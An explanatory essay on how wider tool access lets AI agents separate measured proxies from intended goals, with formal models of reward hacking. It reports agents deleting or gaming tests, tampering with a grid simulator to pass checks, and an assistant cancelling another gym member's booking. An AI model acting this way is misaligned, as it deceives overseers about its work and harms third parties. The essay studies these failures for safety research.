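# How wider tool access changes an AI agent's ability to separate outcomes that people value together

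## Outcomes that usually come together, and what it takes to separate them

People who give an AI agent a task usually judge the result by something they can measure, such as whether a program passes its tests. The measure is useful because a program that passes its tests normally works, which is what they want. AI safety researchers study how an agent can satisfy the measure without achieving what people want. One suspected cause is the range of tools the agent has, such as commands it can run, files it can change, and accounts it can use. A new tool may give the agent a way to do this, but it may also help the agent do the job better.

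An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model is nearly always a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. A tool is anything the agent can call to read from the world or act on it, such as a web browser, a file editor, a shell (the command line through which programmers control a computer) or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). A permission is a rule about what the agent may do with a tool, such as read a folder but not write to it. Tools and permissions together make up the agent's tool access, which determines its action set, meaning every action and sequence of actions it can take. The set includes sequences because an agent can combine tools to do things that no single tool allows. For example, an agent that can read someone's email and open web pages can often reset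 that person's passwords.

Some tools give an agent far more new actions than others. A tool for sending cryptocurrency adds one kind of action, whereas a general-purpose tool, such as one that moves the mouse, lets the agent do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The share of use that went to tools that change things rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and much of that growth came from general-purpose tools. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe how often agents called the tools.

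By late 2026, AI agents commonly have wide access. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI read and write files, run shell commands, fetch web pages and call remote services, all with the developer's full privileges (Li, Huang and colleagues, *Ring-0 by Default*, 2026). Agents that employees build inside sales databases and project trackers often run on the employee's own credentials and reach whatever company data that employee can reach, according to Nudge Security figures reported in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026). On personal computers, Google's Gemini can now operate Mac apps and edit files (AppleInsider, *Gemini can now control Mac apps, but you still shouldn't let it*, 2026). More and more agent tools also request access to the entire disk, against Apple's advice (Bonnett, *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing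 Your Mac's Full Disk Access*, 2026).

What an agent aims at is separate from what it can reach. The intended goal is what the people who set the task want, including what they did not write down. The proxy is the measurable stand-in that they tell or train the agent to achieve, or score it on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants everything in its place but whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot can do well by pushing things under the table. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, describes an agent that has the job of maximising a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require reboots.

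The same gap exists between what a user wants and the request they type. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, treat the request as a lossy projection of what the user has in mind. It leaves out requirements the user took for granted and alternatives they had rejected without writing that down. A longer request narrows the gap only where the user anticipated the problem.

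Decoupling means bringing about one of two outcomes that usually occur together while the other fails to occur or gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming when an agent achieves the proxy but not the intended goal. Decoupling is a little broader because it also includes damage to something people value that nobody was scoring.

### A bug, its tests and two additional tools

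In this example, a coding agent has to repair a bug. The intended goal is a program without the bug. The agent's developers score it on the share of tests that pass afterwards, so that share is the proxy. The values in the table are illustrative and run from 0 to 1.

| Option | Access it requires | Proxy (tests pass) | Intended goal (bug fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | 0 | 0 |
| Partial fix | edit the source code | 0.6 | 0.6 |
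| Full fix | edit the source code | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delete the failing tests | edit the tests | 1.0 | 0 |
| Better fix | edit the source code, run a debugger | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Suppose the agent always picks the option with the highest test score. If it can edit only the source code, it can choose only from the top three rows, and in each of them the proxy and the goal have the same value. It makes the full fix, which its developers would also have chosen.

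If the agent is also allowed to edit the tests, it can raise its score to 1.0 by deleting the failing ones, but the bug remains. If it is instead given a debugger, which lets it pause the code and inspect it as it runs, the highest score comes from a better repair, with proxy and goal both at 0.98. An agent with both additions still deletes the tests because 1.0 is higher than 0.98, so the debugger brings no benefit.

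The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of the danger. For an agent of this sort, a new tool or permission does harm when it adds an option that scores higher on the proxy than the previous best option but does worse on the goal. Programmers often have good reason to edit tests, such as when a test is out of date or a bug calls for a new one, but the permission that allows these edits also lets an agent delete a test to avoid failing it.

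The underlying reason is that tests are, as Belenky and colleagues write, "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it". In the top three rows, the agent can make more tests pass only by improving the code, but once it can write to the test files, it can change the tests instead.

In practice, an agent with access only to the source code can already sometimes separate the proxy from the goal. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known tricks that include writing code that recognises the inputs of particular tests and handles them specially, and making a program stop early and report success. Neither requires editing a test file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds changes to the surrounding machinery, such as the settings that determine which tests run and how long they may take. The proxy and goal agree in the top three rows only because the table omits such options. A row for hard-coding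 the expected answers would read 1.0 and 0, like the row for deleting tests, and it would need no extra permission.

Developers can also remove the deletion option without changing the agent's permissions, by scoring its work with hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* describes training environments that work this way. The agent receives a description of a real bug from a public project, and the scorer runs tests that the agent has not seen. Builders usually copy the project's whole repository and reset it to a date before the fix. The agent may then try to recover the official fix from the environment.

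If the agent succeeds, the hidden tests pass and the bug is gone. A user who wanted a working program has one, but a researcher who wanted the agent to learn to solve problems gets almost nothing. Whether two outcomes have been separated therefore depends on which of them someone wanted, and we can't determine that from the list of actions alone.

### Why people seldom meet the separation

In ordinary work, outcomes of this kind stay together so reliably that people rarely think of them as separate. A case from Australia in August 2026 helps show what had kept one such pair together. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes a gym member, named in the press only as Andrew, who found booking his classes a chore and gave the job to an AI assistant, OpenClaw. The assistant found a way to book far beyond the permitted period. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for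 another class, then asked whether it could move him up. The assistant tried, and in doing so removed another customer from the list.

For most gym members, getting into a full class goes together with waiting their turn. The booking software did not enforce this, because it had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Presumably any member patient enough to study the system's API and write requests by hand could have cancelled someone else's reservation, but hardly anyone would spend an evening on that for a gym class, and most people would think it shabby. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) notes that security expert Bruce Schneier had been telling this sort of story in his talks as a hypothetical.

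Similar restraints usually keep a programmer from making tests pass without fixing the bug. Sometimes the programmer can't do it, for example because a client keeps the tests. Hard-coding answers to several hundred tests is dull and may take a person longer than fixing the bug. Deleting the tests is quick, but it violates professional norms, and a colleague who reviews the change will probably notice. Programmers do sometimes take these shortcuts, for example under a deadline, but rarely enough that a passing test remains good evidence of working code.

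Companies have relied on such restraints more than their access rules suggest. The principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access a task needs, goes back to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that enterprises settled for permissions by role because no one could reset a person's access for every task. A sales manager can therefore open, and perhaps alter, far more records than the day's work requires. Companies can tolerate this because the manager has little reason to go through the other records and would have to answer for doing so.

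An agent that runs on a manager's credentials gets the manager's access, but not necessarily the same restraints. Tedium does not deter it. Its actions are harder to detect because the logs attribute them to the employee, according to Nudge Security, whose figures Markovic reports. Prior approval is also becoming less common. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier, while only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey did not measure how agents behaved, but it suggests that many organisations have removed one restraint before putting another in place.

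Some of the restraints on human workers can carry over to agents. Developers can train a model not to tamper with tests, or to ask before it affects a third party. If someone keeps and reads an agent's transcript, it can be a fuller record than most employers have of their staff's work. How well these substitutes work varies between models and workplaces, and has to be measured.

### Ability, propensity and loss

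An agent has the ability to separate two outcomes if its tools and skill would let it. Its propensity is how often it does so unprompted, and the loss is how much of the intended goal is missed when it does. We often can't infer one of these from evidence about another. The gym case clearly shows ability. It also gives some idea of the loss, because the agent could not reverse the removal (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It provides no estimate of propensity, because nobody knows how many people asked an assistant to book a class that week and got a booking.

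Experiments differ in the same way. Belenky and colleagues used records from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at command-line tasks. In 2,386 of the runs they kept, an agent instructed to look for a way around the check found one and collected the reward, which is good evidence of ability. Another 2,352 runs come from agents without such instructions. The compilers admitted only honest successes to that group, so the absence of exploits there does not show that the agents' propensity is zero.

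To measure propensity, researchers have to let the agent choose how to act and design the task so that cheating is detectable. ImpossibleBench, reviewed in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), uses tests that contradict the written specification. An agent that passes them has violated the specification, so the pass rate serves as a cheating rate. SpecBench, also reviewed there, comes closer to measuring the loss. It compares results on visible tests of single features with results on hidden tests of how the features work together, across 30 programming tasks. An average gap between the two still mixes frequency with severity, because many small shortfalls and a few total failures can produce the same number.

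Stein attributes the tendency to misbehave to the model, and whether that tendency leads to harmful action to the tools. This is a reasonable first approximation, but the tendency also depends on the task. In EvilGenie, another benchmark in the review, reward hacking was more common where the task was ambiguous and the checks were defective or expected wrong answers. A new tool might also change the tendency, for example by making it easier to do the task honestly.

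Suppose the agent in the bug-fixing example has both the debugger and permission to edit the tests, but does not always pursue the highest score. It deletes the tests in a share *q* of its runs and makes the better fix in the rest. The average value for the intended goal is then 0.98 × (1 − *q*), compared with 0.9 for the agent that can edit only the source code, so wider access is better if *q* is below about 8%. If deleting the tests also does lasting damage by letting later bugs through, the value of such a run might be −1 instead of 0, and the threshold drops to about 4%. A developer who knows only that the agent can delete tests cannot tell whether *q* is below the threshold.

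## Formal models: when more available actions make a proxy unsafe

The agent in the bug-fixing example always picks the option with the highest proxy score. A simple result holds for any agent that does this. Let *S* be the set of options the agent has now and *T* a larger set that contains *S*.

1. The best-scoring option in *S* is also in *T*, so the highest proxy score in *T* is at least as high as the highest in *S*.
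2. Step 1 makes no use of the intended goal, so if a new option wins in *T*, its value for the goal can be higher or lower than that of the old winner.

Both outcomes occur in the bug example, where the debugger led to a better repair and permission to edit the tests led to no repair. Step 1 also holds for the goal itself, so wider access never lowers the best result the agent *could* achieve for the user. It can lower the result the user actually gets, because the agent chooses actions by the proxy.

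If the proxy and the goal never differ by more than *e*, that harm costs the user at most 2*e*. The new choice's proxy score is at least as high as the old choice's. The new choice is worth at least its score minus *e*, and the old choice was worth at most its score plus *e*. But developers can rarely count on a small *e*. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

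Adding one action, even one that doesn't look dangerous, can turn the best result into the worst. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that moves between three states. It waits in a common state for a long time, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a large reward, and returns to the common state. If, for illustration, the wait averages 98 steps and the goal's reward is 200, an agent that can only move completes a round in about 100 steps with a total reward of 199, or roughly 2 per step. Its proxy doesn't affect this result because the agent has no choices to make.

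The agent can now also stay where it is, and its proxy has one error, a credit of 10 points for being in the intermediate state. Going round earns 2.1 proxy points per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 10, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. People easily make this kind of error because they tend to reward the steps that lead to what they want as well as the thing itself.

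### Unhackable proxies

Many agents stop well short of the highest score, so a developer might want a proxy that is safe to improve by any amount from any starting point. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when such a proxy exists. The paper compares policies, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation and may include random choices. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower expected value for the goal. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy score never lowers the expected value for the goal.

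Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. If we vary their example by locking the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preferences. It scores the attic alone above the bedroom alone, but the owner values the two equally. Unlocking the kitchen makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner but scores 0, whereas cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1.

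Wider tool access can add pairs of policies that the proxy and the goal rank differently, but it can't remove any, because all the old policies are still available.

A robot that maximises its score cleans the attic whether or not the kitchen is locked, and it might also clean the kitchen if it can get in, so it doesn't follow that the owner should keep the kitchen locked. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts valuable policies with low scores against the proxy even when an agent that pursues the proxy would hardly ever come across them. For example, they say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

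Unhackable proxies become much rarer once the agent can randomize its actions. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable, because a higher score means at least one more counted room is clean, and the kitchen can at most make up for one. But suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. That policy scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the policy with the higher score is now worth less to the owner.

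If the agent can mix its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score.

The full proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* starts from a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these counts. If we plot each policy as a point, with its visit counts as coordinates, all policies with the same proxy score lie on a flat surface, and so do all policies with the same value for the goal. If the two surfaces through any policy cross, they divide the space around it into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy score is higher and the goal's value is lower. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities by any small amount has policies available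 in every direction, including some in that wedge. To rule out such policies, the two surfaces must coincide.

This theorem applies to an agent with two actions as much as to one with two hundred, so taking tools away does not avoid it. It also holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with little randomness.

Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does help. A developer might approve a few complete procedures, such as a full repair, a partial repair and doing nothing, and let the agent choose only among those. The proxy could give both repairs the same score. This proxy is less precise than the goal, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the goal. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list has such a proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the goal.

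The theorem was originally stated for any list with at least two policies that behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. With only two policies, if the goal ranks one higher, a proxy can only copy that order, reverse it or score the two equally. The theorem holds when the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line, which requires at least three policies.

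Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the possible policies or how far the agent optimises. Their theorems only modestly support limiting tools. Withholding a tool removes the reversals that depend on it, but others remain as long as the agent can vary its behaviour gradually. Even with a finite list of policies, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and that proxy may not be the share of passing tests or anything else the developer can measure.

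The definition also covers reversals of any size. A reversal that leaves the user a thousandth of a point worse off makes a proxy hackable, just as a catastrophic one does.

An agent with a perfect proxy can go wrong in a similar way if it misjudges what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats this as a mismatch between the real environment and the agent's model of it. The paper finds that a finite list of policies offers no comparable guarantee. This seems relevant to new tools, since an agent probably knows least about the effects of tools it has rarely used.

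### Proxies that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how much harm a flawed proxy can do. In its model, the world has *L* attributes that a person values, and the person's utility rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only *J* < *L* of these attributes, because nobody can list everything they care about. A resource constraint forces trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

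They apply this to a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the sum of the four squares can't exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

The table is an example based on this model, with starting values of 3, 3, 5 and 5 and a floor of 0 for each attribute.

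| Situation | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Agent can change only A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent can change all four | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the agent can't change C and D, they use 50 of the 100 units of resource, 25 each. The agent spends the other 50 on A and B, and an even split gives the highest sum, with each at 5. If it can change all four attributes, it cuts C and D to 0 and spends all 100 units on A and B, which brings each to √50, or about 7.07. The proxy is then 4.1 points higher than under narrow access, but utility is 5.9 points lower, which puts it below its starting value.

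Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises the last row. If the proxy rises with each attribute it includes and the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its floor. That floor may be tolerable. In the example, a floor of 0 limits the loss to less than 2 points compared with the start.

Their second theorem covers when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, however low, and any attribute the proxy omits, full optimisation eventually brings utility to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the person's preferences and the resource constraint meet a condition: for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. One way to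 satisfy the condition is through diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes.

The remedy in the second row of the table is their Proposition 2. If the omitted attributes stay at their starting values and the proxy weights the included ones as the person would, any gain in the proxy raises utility by the same amount. In the table, both rise by 4.

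In this model, we can think of a permission as setting a floor on how far the agent can reduce an attribute. An agent with read-only access to a company's backups can't reduce them below their present state, but one that can delete them can leave the company with none. A new permission is therefore most dangerous when it lets the agent greatly reduce a valuable, unmeasured attribute. In the gym case, the other customer's place in the class was such an attribute.

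In practice, however, one tool can affect many attributes. A shell can change source code, tests, logs and backups, and a developer can protect only the ones they remember. The agent needs to edit source code to do its job, but its edits can also affect the program's speed, security and readability, which the tests may not measure. A developer who withheld every tool that could harm an omitted attribute would have to withhold the editor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to build an agent that leaves a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

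The model also leaves out the main reason for giving an agent more tools, which is that they let it do more with the same resources. To include this in the illustration, suppose wider access raises the resource limit from 100 to some larger number *R*. An agent that can change all four attributes still cuts C and D to 0, but it now reaches a utility of √(2*R*). If *R* is above 200, more than double the original limit, this exceeds the 20 points available under narrow access, and the user is better off overall despite losing all the diversity and well-being. The user would do better still with the extra resources and with C and D protected. At *R* = 225, utility is 28.7 points with the protection and 21.2 without it.

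### Proxies that work for familiar behaviour

An agent can also separate a proxy from its goal without any new tool, by using existing actions in unusual ways. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars learned to stop on the highway on-ramps and stay there, which human drivers can also do but hardly ever do. This blocked the ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

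Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a reference policy, which represents normal behaviour. A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy may be very inaccurate for behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never shows.

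They then derive a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and in units of the standard deviation under that policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's behaviour differs from the reference policy. It is 0 if the agent takes each action in each situation as often as the reference policy does, and it grows quickly if the agent often does something the reference policy rarely does.

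Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same rise in the proxy is much weaker evidence of success when it comes from unfamiliar behaviour.

The theorem covers only agents that use only combinations of situation and action that also occur under the reference policy. A single call to a tool that the reference policy never used breaks this condition, so the bound no longer applies.

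The guarantee is weaker for tools that the reference policy rarely used. Suppose an agent uses a tool in 20% of its steps and divides the rest as the reference policy does. If the reference policy used the tool in 10% of steps, then with a correlation of 0.8 the bound guarantees a true gain once the proxy has risen by more than 0.2 standard deviations. If the reference policy used it in 1% of steps, the proxy has to rise by more than 1.1 standard deviations, and at 0.1% by more than 3.8. If it never used the tool, χ² is infinite and no rise in the proxy guarantees a true gain.

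A new tool outside the bound is not necessarily dangerous, since the bound covers neither a debugger that nobody has used before nor a new permission to delete tests. To bring a tool within the bound, a developer would need examples of its normal use, perhaps from people or closely supervised agents. They would then have to check that the proxy still correlates with the goal once these examples are included, which requires some way of judging the goal directly.

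Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a training method, based on the bound, that penalises the agent for moving away from the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, the reference policy scored −2,280 on the true reward, and an agent that optimised the proxy without a penalty scored −57,380. An agent trained with the best version of the penalty scored −1,150, fairly close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer who can't measure the true reward could not do.

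Chatbot developers commonly penalise a model for choosing different actions from the reference policy in a given situation. This penalty failed in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The agent gave slightly less insulin at each step, which looked like a small departure, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising departures from the reference policy's overall pattern of situations and actions worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for an agent that makes a long series of tool calls. Rules that check each call separately may therefore miss damage that builds up over many calls.

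*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), a follow-up study, instead trains the agent to do as well as it can in the worst case among all possible true rewards that have the given correlation with the proxy. The method also yields a tighter bound, which guarantees a true gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1. Across several simulated tasks, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one.

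Liu and colleagues' method has the same difficulty with new tools, though. The correlation places no restriction on the reward for actions that the reference policy never takes, so in the worst case these actions are arbitrarily bad. An agent that followed the method perfectly would therefore never use a new tool, however useful. In practice, some of the trained agents did take actions outside the reference policy. The researchers excluded those runs from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately, so the scores are little evidence of how an agent would handle a new tool. The researchers describe how to handle such actions as an open problem.

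A variant of their method may partly solve this problem. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, so evidence about familiar actions also applies to new ones, because a new action's effects on those features determine its reward. But the variant did worse when the researchers scored it with features missing from its training, and a new tool may well affect something that nobody thought to include.

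### How hard the agent optimises

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent fully maximizes the proxy, and in the recommendation example much of the damage occurs near that maximum. Suppose the agent with access to all four attributes wastes no resources. It first uses the spare resources to raise A and B to 5 each, which brings utility to 20, and then takes equally from C and D to raise them further. When the proxy reaches 12, utility is still 19.5. At a proxy of 14, the values are 7, 7, 1 and 1, and utility is back to its starting level of 16. As the proxy rises the last 0.14 points to its maximum, utility falls by nearly 2 more points. An agent with wide access that stops at 12 serves the user almost as well as one with narrow access.

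*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. The starting point is the best policy available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. The agent then pursues a proxy, with a penalty for moving away from that policy. No matter how little information about the designer's wishes the proxy can carry, some combination of proxy and penalty strength makes the agent do better on average than the starting policy. The result requires only that the possible starting policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It doesn't show which proxy a developer should use or how strong the penalty should be.

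They also argue that without such limits, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because a safe proxy would have to contain an impractical amount of information. Their main theorem on this point assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, but people routinely generalise from one case to another, and so do the models that learn from them. An extension of the theorem covers groups of similar outcomes, but it still assumes that learning about one group gives no information about the others. I would therefore treat the catastrophe as a possibility that depends on this assumption.

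Goldilocks' Law limits how hard the agent optimises but does not change the set of policies available to it. An example from the same paper helps show how restricting tools could also matter. A coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Read-only access to the simulator would prevent the second step, and the tests might then catch the first. The agent could still optimise as hard as before, but its code would have to pass tests in a simulator it could not change.

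Tools can also increase how hard an agent optimises. An agent that can run the tests only once has to rely largely on its understanding of the code. If it can run them a thousand times, it can keep trying variations until one passes, even if it passes for the wrong reason. This is technically a larger action set, because it contains longer sequences of actions. But the agent still cannot alter the tests or anything else it could not alter before, so a developer who checks only for new things it can alter would miss the change.

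## Formal models: whether checking can keep up as tools are added

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy leaves out a fixed number of the attributes a person values. In practice, a developer who adds tools can also add checks, so the number of unchecked attributes may rise or fall. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that checking will fall behind because the number of ways to combine tools grows faster than the resources available to check them. Their argument applies a theory from labour economics to AI.

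### Workers with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who pays a fixed wage plus a commission on measured performance. The worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so a commission on one task draws attention away from the others. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, for example, they may concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect creative thinking.

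Sometimes it is best not to offer a bonus at all. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a careless job is worth nothing. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and, on a fixed wage, will divide them as the homeowner asks. But with any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor loses money by spending time on care, so all the effort goes to speed and the job is worthless.

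Employers can also restrict what else a worker does. In this part of the model, the worker can spend working time on private activities, such as personal phone calls. The employer can ban an activity but can't limit the time spent on one it allows. The worker continues with an allowed activity until another hour of it is worth less to them than the commission on an hour of the employer's work.

Suppose an hour of work for the employer produces a value of 1, and *t* hours of a private activity are worth 4√*t* to the worker. With a commission of 80%, the worker spends 6.25 hours on the activity. This time is worth 10 to the worker and displaces work worth 6.25, so both sides can gain if the employer allows the activity and pays a lower fixed wage. With a commission of 40%, the worker spends 25 hours on it. The employer should then ban it, because those hours are worth 20 to the worker but displace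 work worth 25.

When performance is hard to measure, a commission makes the worker's pay depend more on luck, so the best commission is lower. Employers should therefore restrict private activities most where they measure performance worst. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies. They also show that an employer should sometimes ban the more valuable of two activities, because the worker would otherwise spend too long on it.

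For AI agents, this suggests withholding tools most strictly where the checks are weakest. The analogy is loose, because the private activities benefit only the worker, while a developer adds a tool to benefit the user. The results also concern neglect, such as a teacher neglecting creative thinking, rather than cheating. An agent that deletes failing tests is more like a South Carolina teacher Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test.

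### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an agent's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and readability. Call their number *N*.
2. The evaluation covers only *K* of them, and *K* is smaller than *N*.
3. The agent's effort responds to what the evaluation rewards.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
5. An agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions of quality.

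In the fifth axiom, each tool adds one dimension, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Of the *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs of tools, a share α also add one dimension each, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one tool to the other. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) supports the idea that combinations matter, as it attributes the risks of agents more to how tools, data and contexts combine than to single tool calls.

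Under the first four axioms, Proposition 1 states that unchecked dimensions never get more effort than they ideally would, and that the user ends up with less than the best possible result. The agent gives each dimension a weight that combines what the evaluation rewards with what the user wants, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the evaluation counts. Every dimension gets 1 − λ times its true weight, and checked dimensions get an additional amount for the reward. Since effort is limited, only relative weights matter, so the agent moves effort towards the checked dimensions.

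The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent gave an unchecked dimension more than its ideal effort. Unchecked dimensions have the lowest weights relative to their true weights, so the agent would have to give every other dimension more than its ideal effort too, which would exceed the total effort available.

The loss can be large or tiny depending on how much weight the agent gives its score (λ), which the axioms leave open. In one example, all dimensions matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, the reward for each checked dimension matches its true weight, and the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions. With λ at 0.5, the agent puts four times as much effort into a checked dimension as into an unchecked one, and the user gets 94% of the best achievable value. The user gets 99.9% with λ at 0.1 and 69% with λ at 0.9.

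Proposition 2 adds the fifth axiom. If every check uses at least some fixed amount of the budget for checks, and that budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions covered falls towards zero as tools are added. Wang and Huang expect budgets to grow this slowly. Connecting another tool takes about the same work each time, but checking it against all the existing tools takes more work each time. The table uses α = 0.2 and three checks per tool as an example.

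| Tools | Dimensions (minimum) | Checks | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 30 | 100% |
| 21 | 63 | 63 | 100% |
| 50 | 295 | 150 | 51% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 300 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 3,000 | 3% |

With these numbers, the checks can keep up until the agent has 21 tools. The proposition covers what happens as the number of tools grows without limit, so it is no particular reason to worry about an agent with ten tools.

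### Whether the dimensions multiply that fast

Coverage falls in the table because α stays at 0.2 however many tools there are. If each tool instead interacts with about six others regardless of the total, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a fixed number of checks per tool is enough to keep up. Wang and Huang defend the axiom by arguing that α can't be zero, since nobody would combine tools that never interact, but this doesn't show that α stays constant.

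Two collections of tools suggest that the number of linked pairs may grow more slowly than the number of possible pairs. *ParaAgent* (2026) maps 50,011 tools, using language models to judge whether one tool needs another's output or tends to come before it. The map links 142,245 pairs, about 0.01% of all possible pairs, so each tool has fewer than six partners on average. Checking each tool and each linked pair once would take fewer than four checks per tool. The 573 tools in *Graph RAG-Tool Fusion* (2025) have 6.3 dependencies each on average, which links roughly 1–2% of pairs. The share of linked pairs is around a hundred times smaller in the larger collection, while the number of partners per tool is similar.

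This is weak evidence, because the two collections are not stages of one growing tool set and their makers recorded dependencies differently. A developer who equips a single agent will choose tools that work together, so a larger share of that agent's tool pairs will interact than in a public library of sports and finance tools. Some tools also interact without depending on each other. For example, a tool that reads private messages and one that posts to a public website each work alone, but an agent that has both can leak the messages.

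Counting tools can also mislead because several tools may give the same access. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code. Removing the dedicated tool lowers *T* by one but may not remove any ability. Conversely, a shell counts as only one tool despite all the programs it can run.

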